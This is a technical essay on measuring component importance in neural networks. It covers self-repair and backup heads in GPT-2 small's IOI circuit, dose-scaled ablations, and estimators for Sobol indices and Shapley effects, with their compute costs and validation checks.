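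The best standard attribution method that Gong and colleagues ran on the intact network scored 66.5% on the same test, and single ablations scored 60.3%. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage gave about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. The result isn't an artefact of normalisation, since fixing the normalisation statistics raised the figure to 98.3%. However, a simple method without ablation did nearly as well, scoring 93% by ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name-movers.

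Gong and colleagues then tested whether the backups' response caused the repair. After ablating the name-movers, they held the documented backups at their normal outputs so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The name-movers had contributed 2.52 by direct logit attribution, but removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28, so the rest of the network made up about 2.24. The backups' response accounts for roughly a quarter of that, unless other components also compensated when the backups were held fixed.

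Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the score and how much of the repair each head carried was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method always did more damage than ablating them together with ten random heads. On average, though, a refined form of attribution patching that uses only the intact network beat random heads by at least as much.

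### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that apparent self-repair comes from connections that are already active before ablation. On their dose scale, 1 is a component's own activation and $-1$ is its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Deleting a component tests only one dose per prompt, so it can't distinguish a later component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the dose.

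They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons, and swapping its activations with those from the partner prompt removed 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's dose and measured the contribution of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". The contribution is the margin lost when a direction takes the activation it has on the partner prompt, with the core there dosed correspondingly. Their model is a straight line,

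$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core. A component that switched on only after serious damage would instead give a flat section followed by a rise.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$ explained 65% to 91% of the variation at $\pm 0.5$. Slopes tended to be steeper for later directions whose weights were better aligned with the core's output, and this alignment does not depend on any intervention.

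One neuron in Gemma lowered the verdict margin (summed over a true and a false statement) by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 1.1 when the core was fully swapped. The featured neuron's effect in Llama changed only from $-0.10$ to $+0.04$, in a model whose total effect was 7.8. A line can fit a component's response well even if that response accounts for very little of the repair. The tests at $\pm 0.5$ lie between doses used for the fit, so they rule out abrupt switches better than gentle curves.

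The same test on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit used two of the name-movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which earlier work had found to suppress whatever token the network was about to predict, had by far the steepest slope, at $-0.89$. Ahmad and colleagues label five of the seven as backups, and the slopes of those five sum to $-0.31$. One of the other three heads had a curved response, which became linear when head 10.7 was added to the core.

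*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) provides independent evidence of opposition in undamaged networks. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly cancelled the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. Changing the strength of a layer's contribution changed the correction roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also removes the correction to it, which would look like repair. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so correction between whole layers can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

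### Backup or opponent?

The two accounts are easier to compare in a small network where component A writes 2 towards the correct answer. In the first version, B is a backup that writes 0 when A is on and 1 when A is off. In the second, B opposes A, writing $-1$ when A is on and 0 when A is off, and the rest of the network adds 1.

| | B is a backup | B opposes A |
|---|---|---|
| Output, intact | 2 | 2 |
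| Output, A ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Output, B ablated | 2 | 3 |
| Output, both ablated | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction between A and B | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Squared effect of ablating B, before and after removing A | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 |

Ablating A lowers the output by 1 in both versions, although A writes 2, so both appear to compensate for half the loss. The interaction is also the same in both. The gap between 1.30 and 0.67 in GPT-2 small is therefore not enough to show that the network has backups. The last row distinguishes the two cases. By this test, the eight documented heads are backups as a group, since removing them lowers the output by 0.30 at first and by 1.02 once the name-movers are gone.

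The backup and the opponent have the same slope on the dose scale. If we set $\lambda = 1$ when A is on and $\lambda = 0$ when it is off, the backup contributes $1 - \lambda$ and the opponent contributes $-\lambda$. Both slopes are $-1$, so both components are counterweights by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. A negative slope shows that a component responds to the core in the intact network, but not whether it normally helps, hinders or does nothing.

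The strongest evidence for a proportional response under deletion comes from Gong and colleagues. They weakened the three name-movers in steps of 25% and measured the further damage from ablating one documented backup. The average damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups are therefore already active in the intact network, and on average they do not switch on at a threshold. Averaging over eight heads and many prompts could still hide abrupt changes that occur at different points in individual cases.

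Gong and colleagues' measurements are also consistent with some heads opposing the name-movers. After the name-movers were removed, the direct contribution of the documented backups rose by 1.11, but that of the 133 remaining heads rose by slightly more, from $-0.77$ to $+0.39$. Much of the latter rise may come from heads such as 10.7 ceasing to suppress the name. Gong and colleagues also froze the eight heads whose direct contribution had changed the most, a set that often included 10.7. This caused a drop of 1.62, nearly three times the drop from freezing the documented backups. They treat the larger drop as an overestimate of the backups' role, but we would expect it if 10.7, once frozen, kept suppressing a name that the name-movers no longer promoted.

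Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as a typical backup because its direct contribution triples, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they zero the name-movers, but Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of $-0.012$ for it, within two standard errors of zero. The difference may come from what replaces the name-movers' output. Swapping changes which name the name-movers write, while zeroing also removes whatever they write on both prompts, and head 10.6 might respond to that loss.

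This possibility limits where the dose account applies. Its lines hold between the two natural activations, and ordinary ablations often fall outside that range. Replacing one of the two name-movers with its average gave a value outside the range for 40% of prompt pairs. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that doesn't respond near the intact state and acts only after an ablation would contradict their explanation. Head 10.6 may be such a component, and a researcher could test this by measuring its response at several points between its normal input and complete deletion of the name-movers.

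The experiments support a mixed explanation for GPT-2 small. When the name-movers are missing, some heads do more of the same job, and at least one stops working against them. Both responses are mostly gradual and begin with small disturbances. Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation is too strong if it means there are no backups, but their evidence counts against the idea that spare heads sit unused until a failure.

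### Choosing a score for a purpose

Each purpose calls for a different comparison, and the IOI heads show how far apart the answers can be.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Result for the three name-movers |
|---|---|---|
| Prune a group and keep everything else | Loss from ablating it in the intact network | 0.28 |
| Learn what it is worth without its backups | Loss from ablating it after removing them | 1.00 |
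| Describe what it writes in ordinary runs | Direct contribution to the margin | 2.52 |

For pruning, 0.28 is the right figure, even if it understates what the heads normally do. But it applies only while the backups remain, so a researcher who prunes several components should ablate the whole planned set together. If components may fail at random, the average over random masks is more suitable, as long as the failure rate is realistic and nothing disables several components at once. Restoring a component tests whether it can carry a signal by itself, which matters more for steering a model than for pruning it.

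A Shapley value computed from these ablations would give the name-movers 0.64 and the backups 0.66, which add up to the joint loss of 1.30. This divides credit reasonably between the groups, but neither number predicts the result of any ablation. For a redundant component, it is more informative to report the loss from ablating it with its backup present and with its backup removed.

Permanently removing a behaviour, such as a dangerous one, requires the most demanding test. A small loss from a single ablation may mean that a backup component has taken over, so the researcher should search for components that have become more important, ablate those too, and repeat the search. Even after all eleven heads are ablated, GPT-2 small still has a margin of 1.27, down from 2.57.

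## Which estimators work, and what do they cost?

Sobol indices and Shapley effects are averages over every possible input, but a researcher has only a few hundred or a few thousand runs of the network. The true value of an index is called the estimand, and the procedure that approximates it from those runs is called the estimator. Two good estimators of the same index agree if the sample is large enough, but with 500 prompts their errors can differ enough to produce opposite rankings of two components.

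### Two formulas for the total index

The standard design starts with two tables, A and B, each with $N$ rows of random input settings. For each input $X_i$, the analyst makes another table by copying A and replacing its $X_i$ column with the one from B, so each row differs from the same row of A only in $X_i$. Let $Y_n$ be the output for row $n$ of A, and let $Y_n^{(i)}$ be the output for row $n$ of the new table.

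Jansen's formula is the redraw formula for the total index, with sample averages in place of exact ones:

$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{\hat V} \cdot \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_n - Y_n^{(i)}\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated output variance. Jansen's paper appeared in 1999, but Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, credit the formula to a 1982 paper in Russian by Šaltenis and Dzemyda.

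The older product form, from Homma and Saltelli, multiplies the two outputs instead. With the other inputs held fixed, the outputs are independent draws with the same mean $m$, so their product averages $m^2$. The average of $m^2$ over the other inputs, minus the squared overall mean, is the variance that those inputs explain, and the total index is whatever they leave unexplained:

$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{\hat V}\Bigl[\hat V + \bar Y^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Y_n Y_n^{(i)}\Bigr].$$

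If $\bar Y$ and $\hat V$ come from table A, the bracket exceeds Jansen's numerator by half the difference between the average of $Y_n^2$ and the average of $(Y_n^{(i)})^2$. This difference is noise that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but in a finite sample it is large when the average output is far from zero.

Let $Y = 10 + X_1 + 0.5X_2$, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The total indices are 0.80 and 0.20. The standard errors in the table are for $N = 500$ and leave out the error in $\hat V$, which affects both inputs equally.

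| Estimator | Error for $X_1$ | Error for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Product form | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Product form, after subtracting 10 from every output | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The product form ranks $X_2$ above $X_1$ about one time in seven, while Jansen's formula almost never does. Interpretability researchers could easily run into this problem, because a logit difference has a positive average on any task the network usually gets right. Subtracting that average before estimating the indices removes most of the noise.

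Another product form takes the products from runs based on table B but the mean and variance from table A. If the model ignores an input, swapping that input doesn't change the output, so both formulas above give exactly zero. This form instead gives the difference between two independent averages of $Y^2$, divided by the variance. In the example, that score would have a standard error of 1.1.

Multiplying outputs isn't a problem in itself. Janon and colleagues, and separately Monod and colleagues, calculate the mean and variance from both sets of runs in the product, which makes the numerator algebraically identical to Jansen's.

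### How the formulas compare in tests

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight estimators while randomising the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of runs (10 to 1,000), the input distributions, the sampling method and the test function. They built each function from ten simple curves, such as a cubic or a sine wave, and included 30–50% of the possible pairwise interactions and 10–30% of the three-way ones. Earlier comparisons had usually fixed the test function and varied only the number of runs, so the best-performing estimator could depend on the function chosen.

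The median correlation between an estimator's ranking and the true one was about 0.9 for Jansen's formula, for the version by Janon and Monod, and for a method by Razavi and Gupta. It was about 0.35 for the two older product forms and 0.2 for a design with three tables. Some of the weaker estimators' correlations were negative, meaning their rankings partly reversed the true order. In those cases, the Homma–Saltelli formula had typically given 25–75% of the inputs a total index below zero, which is impossible for a true total index.

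The random functions had no exact solutions, so Puy and colleagues calculated the "true" indices with Jansen's formula and 2,048 rows. This may slightly favour that formula, but not enough to explain the size of the gap. The Razavi–Gupta method ranked inputs well but overestimated all the indices, so it is suitable for ranking inputs but not for estimating their shares of variance. With 2 to 20 runs per input, the good estimators already reached a correlation of about 0.9, though that average includes many easy cases where a few inputs dominate.

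Lo Piano and colleagues studied how to allocate a fixed number of runs. With more than two tables, an analyst can compare each run with several others and get more squared differences from the same number of runs. For six inputs and about 500 runs, the two-table design gives 384 differences from 64 rows. Ten tables of one row each give 2,700 differences, but these come from only ten random points. On seven test functions with known indices, designs with fewer tables and more varied points did better.

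The same reasoning applies to donors. Suppose an experimenter uses $N$ prompts with $K$ donors each, and the squared effect of a swap has variance $b$ between prompts and $w$ between donors for the same prompt. The variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{b}{N} + \frac{w}{NK} .$$

For a fixed number of swaps, $NK$, this is smallest when $K = 1$. Using more donors per prompt saves only unmodified runs, which are a small part of the compute when there are many components. Using a new prompt for every donor is therefore better unless prompts are scarce.

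Random masks allow another way to save model runs. When the coin is fair, redrawing a switch leaves it unchanged half the time, which wastes the run. Flipping the switch every time doubles the average squared difference, so the total index is the mean squared change divided by $4\hat V$ instead of $2\hat V$. In the three-component toy network at $x = z = 1$, flipping A changes the output by 1 or 2, depending on whether B is on. The mean squared change is 2.5 and the variance is 15/16, which gives the correct index of 2/3.

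### Shapley effects for independent inputs

If the inputs are independent, Shapley effects take no more model runs to estimate than total indices. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) gives a Monte Carlo method for this case. The method draws one row from table A, one row from table B, and a random order of the inputs. It runs the model on the row from A, then replaces that row's inputs one at a time, in the random order, with their values from the row from B. Running the model again after each replacement gives the outputs $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_d$, where $y_0$ is the output for the original row from A.

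Half the squared difference between $y_0$ and $y_j$ estimates the variance that remains when only the first $j$ inputs are unknown. The input in position $j$ therefore receives

$$\tfrac12 (y_0 - y_j)^2 - \tfrac12 (y_0 - y_{j-1})^2 ,$$

and the average over many rows and orders, divided by $\hat V$, is its Shapley effect. A single row can give a negative amount, but the average converges to the correct value. Each row takes $d + 1$ runs. For the components of a network, this works with random masks.

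### Song, Nelson and Staum's algorithm

Dependent inputs make sampling harder because the analyst can't redraw one input without considering the others. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, by Song, Nelson and Staum, provides the usual method, which has a random-permutation version.

1. Run the model on $N_v$ random inputs to estimate the output variance.
2. Put the inputs in a random order, and let the set $J$ contain the first of them.
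3. Draw values for the inputs outside $J$. Then draw several values for the inputs in $J$ from their distribution given the values outside it. Run the model on each combination and calculate the variance of the outputs.
4. Add the next input in the order to $J$ and repeat step 3. Once $J$ contains every input, use the variance from step 1.
5. Credit each input with the change in variance when it joined $J$, divided by the output variance.
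6. Repeat from step 2 for $m$ random orders and average the credits.

With $N_o$ draws outside $J$ and $N_i$ draws inside it for each of those, the cost is

$$N_v + m(d-1)N_oN_i .$$

Song and colleagues recommend $N_o = 1$ and $N_i = 3$, with $m$ as large as possible. A variance calculated from three outputs is very rough, but dividing the sum of squares by two instead of three makes it correct on average, so the errors cancel over many orders. They would not cancel for the closed index, because estimating it from averages of three outputs adds a third of the remaining variance to the explained variance.

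Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) confirmed these settings on small examples in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*. For a fixed amount of computation, the choice of $N_o$ and $N_i$ hardly affected the estimates' error but did affect their confidence intervals. The researchers calculated these intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the existing results with replacement and measures how much the estimates change. For independent inputs, the share of 90% intervals that contained the true value approached 90% as the sample grew.

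This failed when inputs were strongly correlated. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the coverage of intervals for the total index, which the same algorithm estimates, first approached 90% and then fell as the number of runs increased. At 0.99, the true values lay outside the bootstrap distributions for both correlated inputs. The estimates had a small bias that Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque could not explain, and more runs narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Network components are often nearly functions of one another, so I would not trust such an interval for them without a separate check.

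With few inputs, an analyst can go through every ordering of the inputs instead of sampling orderings. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduces the computation this takes from $d! \cdot d$ to $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and its method also works when inputs are dependent. For 24 blocks, the count falls from about $10^{25}$ to 17 million, but for 144 heads even $2^d$ is too large to be practical.

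Step 3 is the more basic obstacle in a network. If the activations outside $J$ identify the prompt, those inside $J$ have only one possible value. Every variance in that step is then zero, and more runs would not change the equal split of $1/d$.

### Estimating from existing data

*Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) uses nearest neighbours when an analyst has a dataset but cannot draw conditional samples. To estimate how much the output varies when certain inputs are known, the method takes an observation, finds the few others with the closest values for those inputs, and calculates the variance of their outputs. It needs no new model runs, which is helpful when the only data are recorded activations.

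The method requires neighbours that are close to each prompt. If the 768 numbers in the output of a GPT-2 small block were independent standard normal variables, the closest of 10,000 other prompts would be only about 9% closer than a typical one. The neighbours would be almost a random sample, so the model's outputs would vary almost as much across them as across the whole dataset, and the block would appear to explain almost none of the output variance.

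Exact matching errs in the opposite direction, because every activation vector in the sample is unique and so appears to explain everything. Real activations vary mainly along fewer than 768 directions, so a nearest-neighbour estimate would probably fall between these extremes. Its exact value would depend on the number of prompts, the number of neighbours and the distance measure at least as much as on the network.

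One alternative is to train a predictor on some prompts and measure how much of the output variance it explains on others. This prevents memorised prompts from counting as explained variance, but the score then depends on the predictor. Another alternative is to reduce each activation to a single number, such as the component's direct contribution to the logit difference. This makes estimation much easier but changes the estimand, because it discards the information that the component passes to later components.

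### Stand-in models

A single simulation may take days, so engineers often can't run thousands of them. They instead run a few hundred, fit a fast approximation to the results and calculate the scores from the approximation. Kriging, a common choice, models the unknown function as a random smooth surface that passes through the known results. It gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every other point.

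Iooss and Prieur estimated Shapley effects from stand-in models of a standard test function with three inputs. Stand-ins fitted to 50, 100 and 200 runs of the function predicted 78%, 88% and 98% of the output variance at new points. Only the stand-in fitted to 200 runs gave satisfactory Shapley effects, and the estimates became much worse as the fit declined.

They then studied an ultrasonic inspection of a weld, with 11 inputs, several of them strongly correlated. They were limited to 500 runs. The stand-in predicted 87% of the variance, compared with 25% for a linear model, and they evaluated it about 300,000 times to estimate the Shapley effects. Three inputs had small effects totaling about 6%. Fixing those inputs lowered the stand-in's output variance by 5.3%, which helps check the arithmetic but not the stand-in's accuracy.

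In the weld study, stand-ins fitted to only 100 or 200 runs gave similar Shapley effects, even though they predicted new outputs worse than a constant would. This is hard to reconcile with the first test. A poor predictor may sometimes identify the right inputs, or the agreement may be partly luck. Either way, stable scores don't prove that the stand-in is accurate.

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque separate the two sources of error. They draw 300 possible surfaces that agree with the known runs and calculate the Shapley effects for each. Differences between surfaces measure the stand-in's error, while bootstrapping within each surface measures the sampling error. In a simple linear example with ten runs, the stand-in's error was larger than the sampling error. With 200 runs of the function that Iooss and Prieur used, the stand-in's error was small. The estimates were also more precise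 than those from 4,600 runs of the function itself, because evaluating the stand-in took so little computation that a much larger sample was possible.

Interpretability researchers already use stand-in models for ablation games, such as COAR's linear model and ProxySPEX's decision trees. Running a network usually takes little compute by engineering standards, so stand-ins help mainly with finding interactions, which would otherwise take too many runs. Reported intervals should include the stand-in's error as well as the variation between masks. Few applications of kriging have hundreds of inputs, so it is a less obvious choice for 144 heads than trees or sparse regression.

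### Rare failures

An engineer may care less about how much an output varies than about whether it crosses a dangerous threshold. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) therefore replaces the output with an indicator that equals 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and calls the resulting scores target Shapley effects.

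The ranking can reverse. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where $X_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $X_2$ is 10 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. $X_1$ accounts for 91% of the variance of $Y$. If failure means $Y > 5$, it happens exactly when $X_2 = 10$, so $X_2$ accounts for all the variance of the failure indicator and $X_1$ for none. Similarly, a component that causes rare wrong answers could have a negligible share of the variance in the logit difference.

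Failure indicators also create interactions. For two parallel pumps that each fail 10% of the time, the state of either pump alone explains 9% of the variance in system failure. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 82%, which the Shapley effects divide equally between the pumps.

Rare failures are expensive to study. Estimating a failure probability of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 random runs. In June 2026, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, showed how to calculate target Shapley effects from failed runs alone, once an earlier analysis has produced them. Let $p$ be the failure probability, $f_A$ the density of the inputs in a set $A$, and $f_{A \mid F}$ their density among failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure given $X_A$ is $p f_{A\mid F}/f_A$. The closed index of the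 indicator is the variance of that probability divided by $p(1-p)$, which simplifies to

$$S_A^{\mathrm{clo}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left( E\!\left[\frac{f_{A\mid F}(X_A)}{f_A(X_A)} \,\Big|\, \text{failure}\right] - 1\right).$$

The ratio measures how overrepresented certain input values are among failures. In the pump example, pump 1 is down in every system failure but only 10% of the time overall, so the ratio is 10. With $p = 0.01$, the formula gives $(0.01/0.99) \times 9 = 0.09$, as expected.

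Monteiro and colleagues use half of the failed runs to estimate the density and the other half to average the ratio, then combine the indices over random orders of the inputs. This avoids nearest-neighbour methods, which earlier work had generally limited to about ten inputs. In a test with 30 correlated inputs, 5,000 failed runs and 100 orders, a mixture of five Gaussian distributions gave the most precise results overall and took about an hour and a half. Normalizing flows, a more flexible neural method, took 26 hours and estimated the largest effects poorly.

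The second test used a forest fire model with ten inputs and a failure probability of about one in ten thousand. The results from three density estimators agreed with one another but not with the reference values. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that all three made a similar error, or that the sampled orders were unrepresentative. They also provide error bounds that need no new runs, but these cover only how far an estimate may be from its own average, so they leave out bias in the density estimate.

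Densities of activation vectors would be at least as hard to estimate as conditional variances. With random masks, the experimenter knows the density in advance. If each component is on or off with equal probability, and component $i$ is off in a share $q_i$ of the failed runs, its first-order index is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}(2q_i - 1)^2 .$$

A researcher can reuse the failed runs from an existing masking experiment to score single components. Scoring larger sets of components still requires enough failures to estimate how often each pattern of switches occurs.

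### Counting runs

The table compares the compute each method needs for GPT-2 small, with 500 prompts or rows where the method uses them. The figures for the dependent case use 500 random orders with $N_o = 1$ and $N_i = 3$, and exclude the runs for the overall variance.

| Method | Number of runs | 24 blocks | 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total indices | $N(d+1)$ | 12,500 | 72,500 |
| First-order and total indices | $N(d+2)$ | 13,000 | 73,000 |
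| Swap and zero each component | $N(2d+1)$ | 24,500 | 144,500 |
| Shapley effects, independent inputs | $N(d+1)$ | 12,500 | 72,500 |
| Shapley effects, dependent inputs | $3m(d-1)$ | 34,500 | 214,500 |
| ProxySPEX, largest rule | $8d\log_2 d$ | 880 | 8,300 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^d$ | 17 million | $2 \times 10^{43}$ |

ProxySPEX appears to take the least compute because its runs are counted differently from the others. In most of the table, a run means one pass of the network on one prompt. In the experiment on Llama's attention heads, each run measured accuracy on 120 questions under one mask, so 8,300 masks would take about a million passes, more than any other method in the table except exact Shapley values. The number of passes depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the output on one prompt or the average performance on a dataset.

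A set of random masks can also give every component's first-order index without extra model runs, by comparing the average output with the component on and off. However, the index squares that difference, so noise produces a positive score. With $N$ fair masks, even a component with no effect gets an index of about $1/N$ on average. For 500 masks and 144 heads, these spurious scores would add up to 0.29, so the heads could appear to explain 29% of the variance when they explained nothing individually. With 8,300 masks, the total falls to less than 0.02.

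The choice of 500 prompts also needs checking. In factual recall, the first MLP block's swap score was 0.181, with a published interval of 0.13 to 0.24, which implies a standard error of about 15% of the score. If the effects of swaps followed a normal distribution, 500 pairs of prompts would give about 6%. The larger error makes sense because the effect came mainly from a few relations. Reducing the error to 5% would take nearly ten times as many pairs, or about 235,000 runs to swap and zero all 24 blocks.

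### Testing an estimator against known answers

The easiest check is to run an estimator on a function whose indices are known. Lo Piano and colleagues include a product of six functions of the form

$$\frac{|4x_i - 2| + a_i}{1 + a_i},$$

with $x_i$ uniform between 0 and 1 and $a = (0, 0.5, 3, 9, 99, 99)$. The exact total indices are about 0.69, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.01 for the first four inputs and 0.0001 for the last two. Setting every $a_i$ to zero makes all the inputs equally important and the interactions much stronger. A researcher planning to score 144 heads should test an estimator with 144 inputs and the same number of runs, since good results with six inputs may not carry over.

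Such functions test the arithmetic, but not whether the score suits a network. Testing that requires a network with a known mechanism, either built by hand or compiled from a simple program into a transformer's weights. The networks that compute $2A + C$, $A + B + C$ and $2B + C$ are useful because an estimator based on recordings should give all three the same scores, whereas one meant to measure causal influence should distinguish them. Adding a backup component or a correction that is active only after an ablation would test the cases that cause the most trouble in real networks. Guo and colleagues' simulation with two blocks was a small test of this kind.

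In a real network, some scores are known to be zero. Replacing a component's activation with itself must leave the output unchanged, as must replacing a recorded copy that no later component reads. A nonzero score in either case points to a bug or numerical error.

Confidence intervals should cover ranks as well as scores. The researcher can resample the prompts, recalculate every component's score from the same resampled set, and report how often each component ranks first or in the top five. Checking whether two components' intervals overlap is less informative, because the same difficult prompts may raise or lower both scores together. If several prompts share a subject or template, the researcher should resample them as a group, since treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

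Repeating the analysis with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on the sampled prompts, donors or masks. Differences between models retrained with different seeds may instead reflect different mechanisms, so they should be reported separately. Neither kind of repetition detects an error that every run shares. In the forest-fire test, three estimators agreed but were wrong, and the error was found only by comparing them with reference values from a much larger sample.
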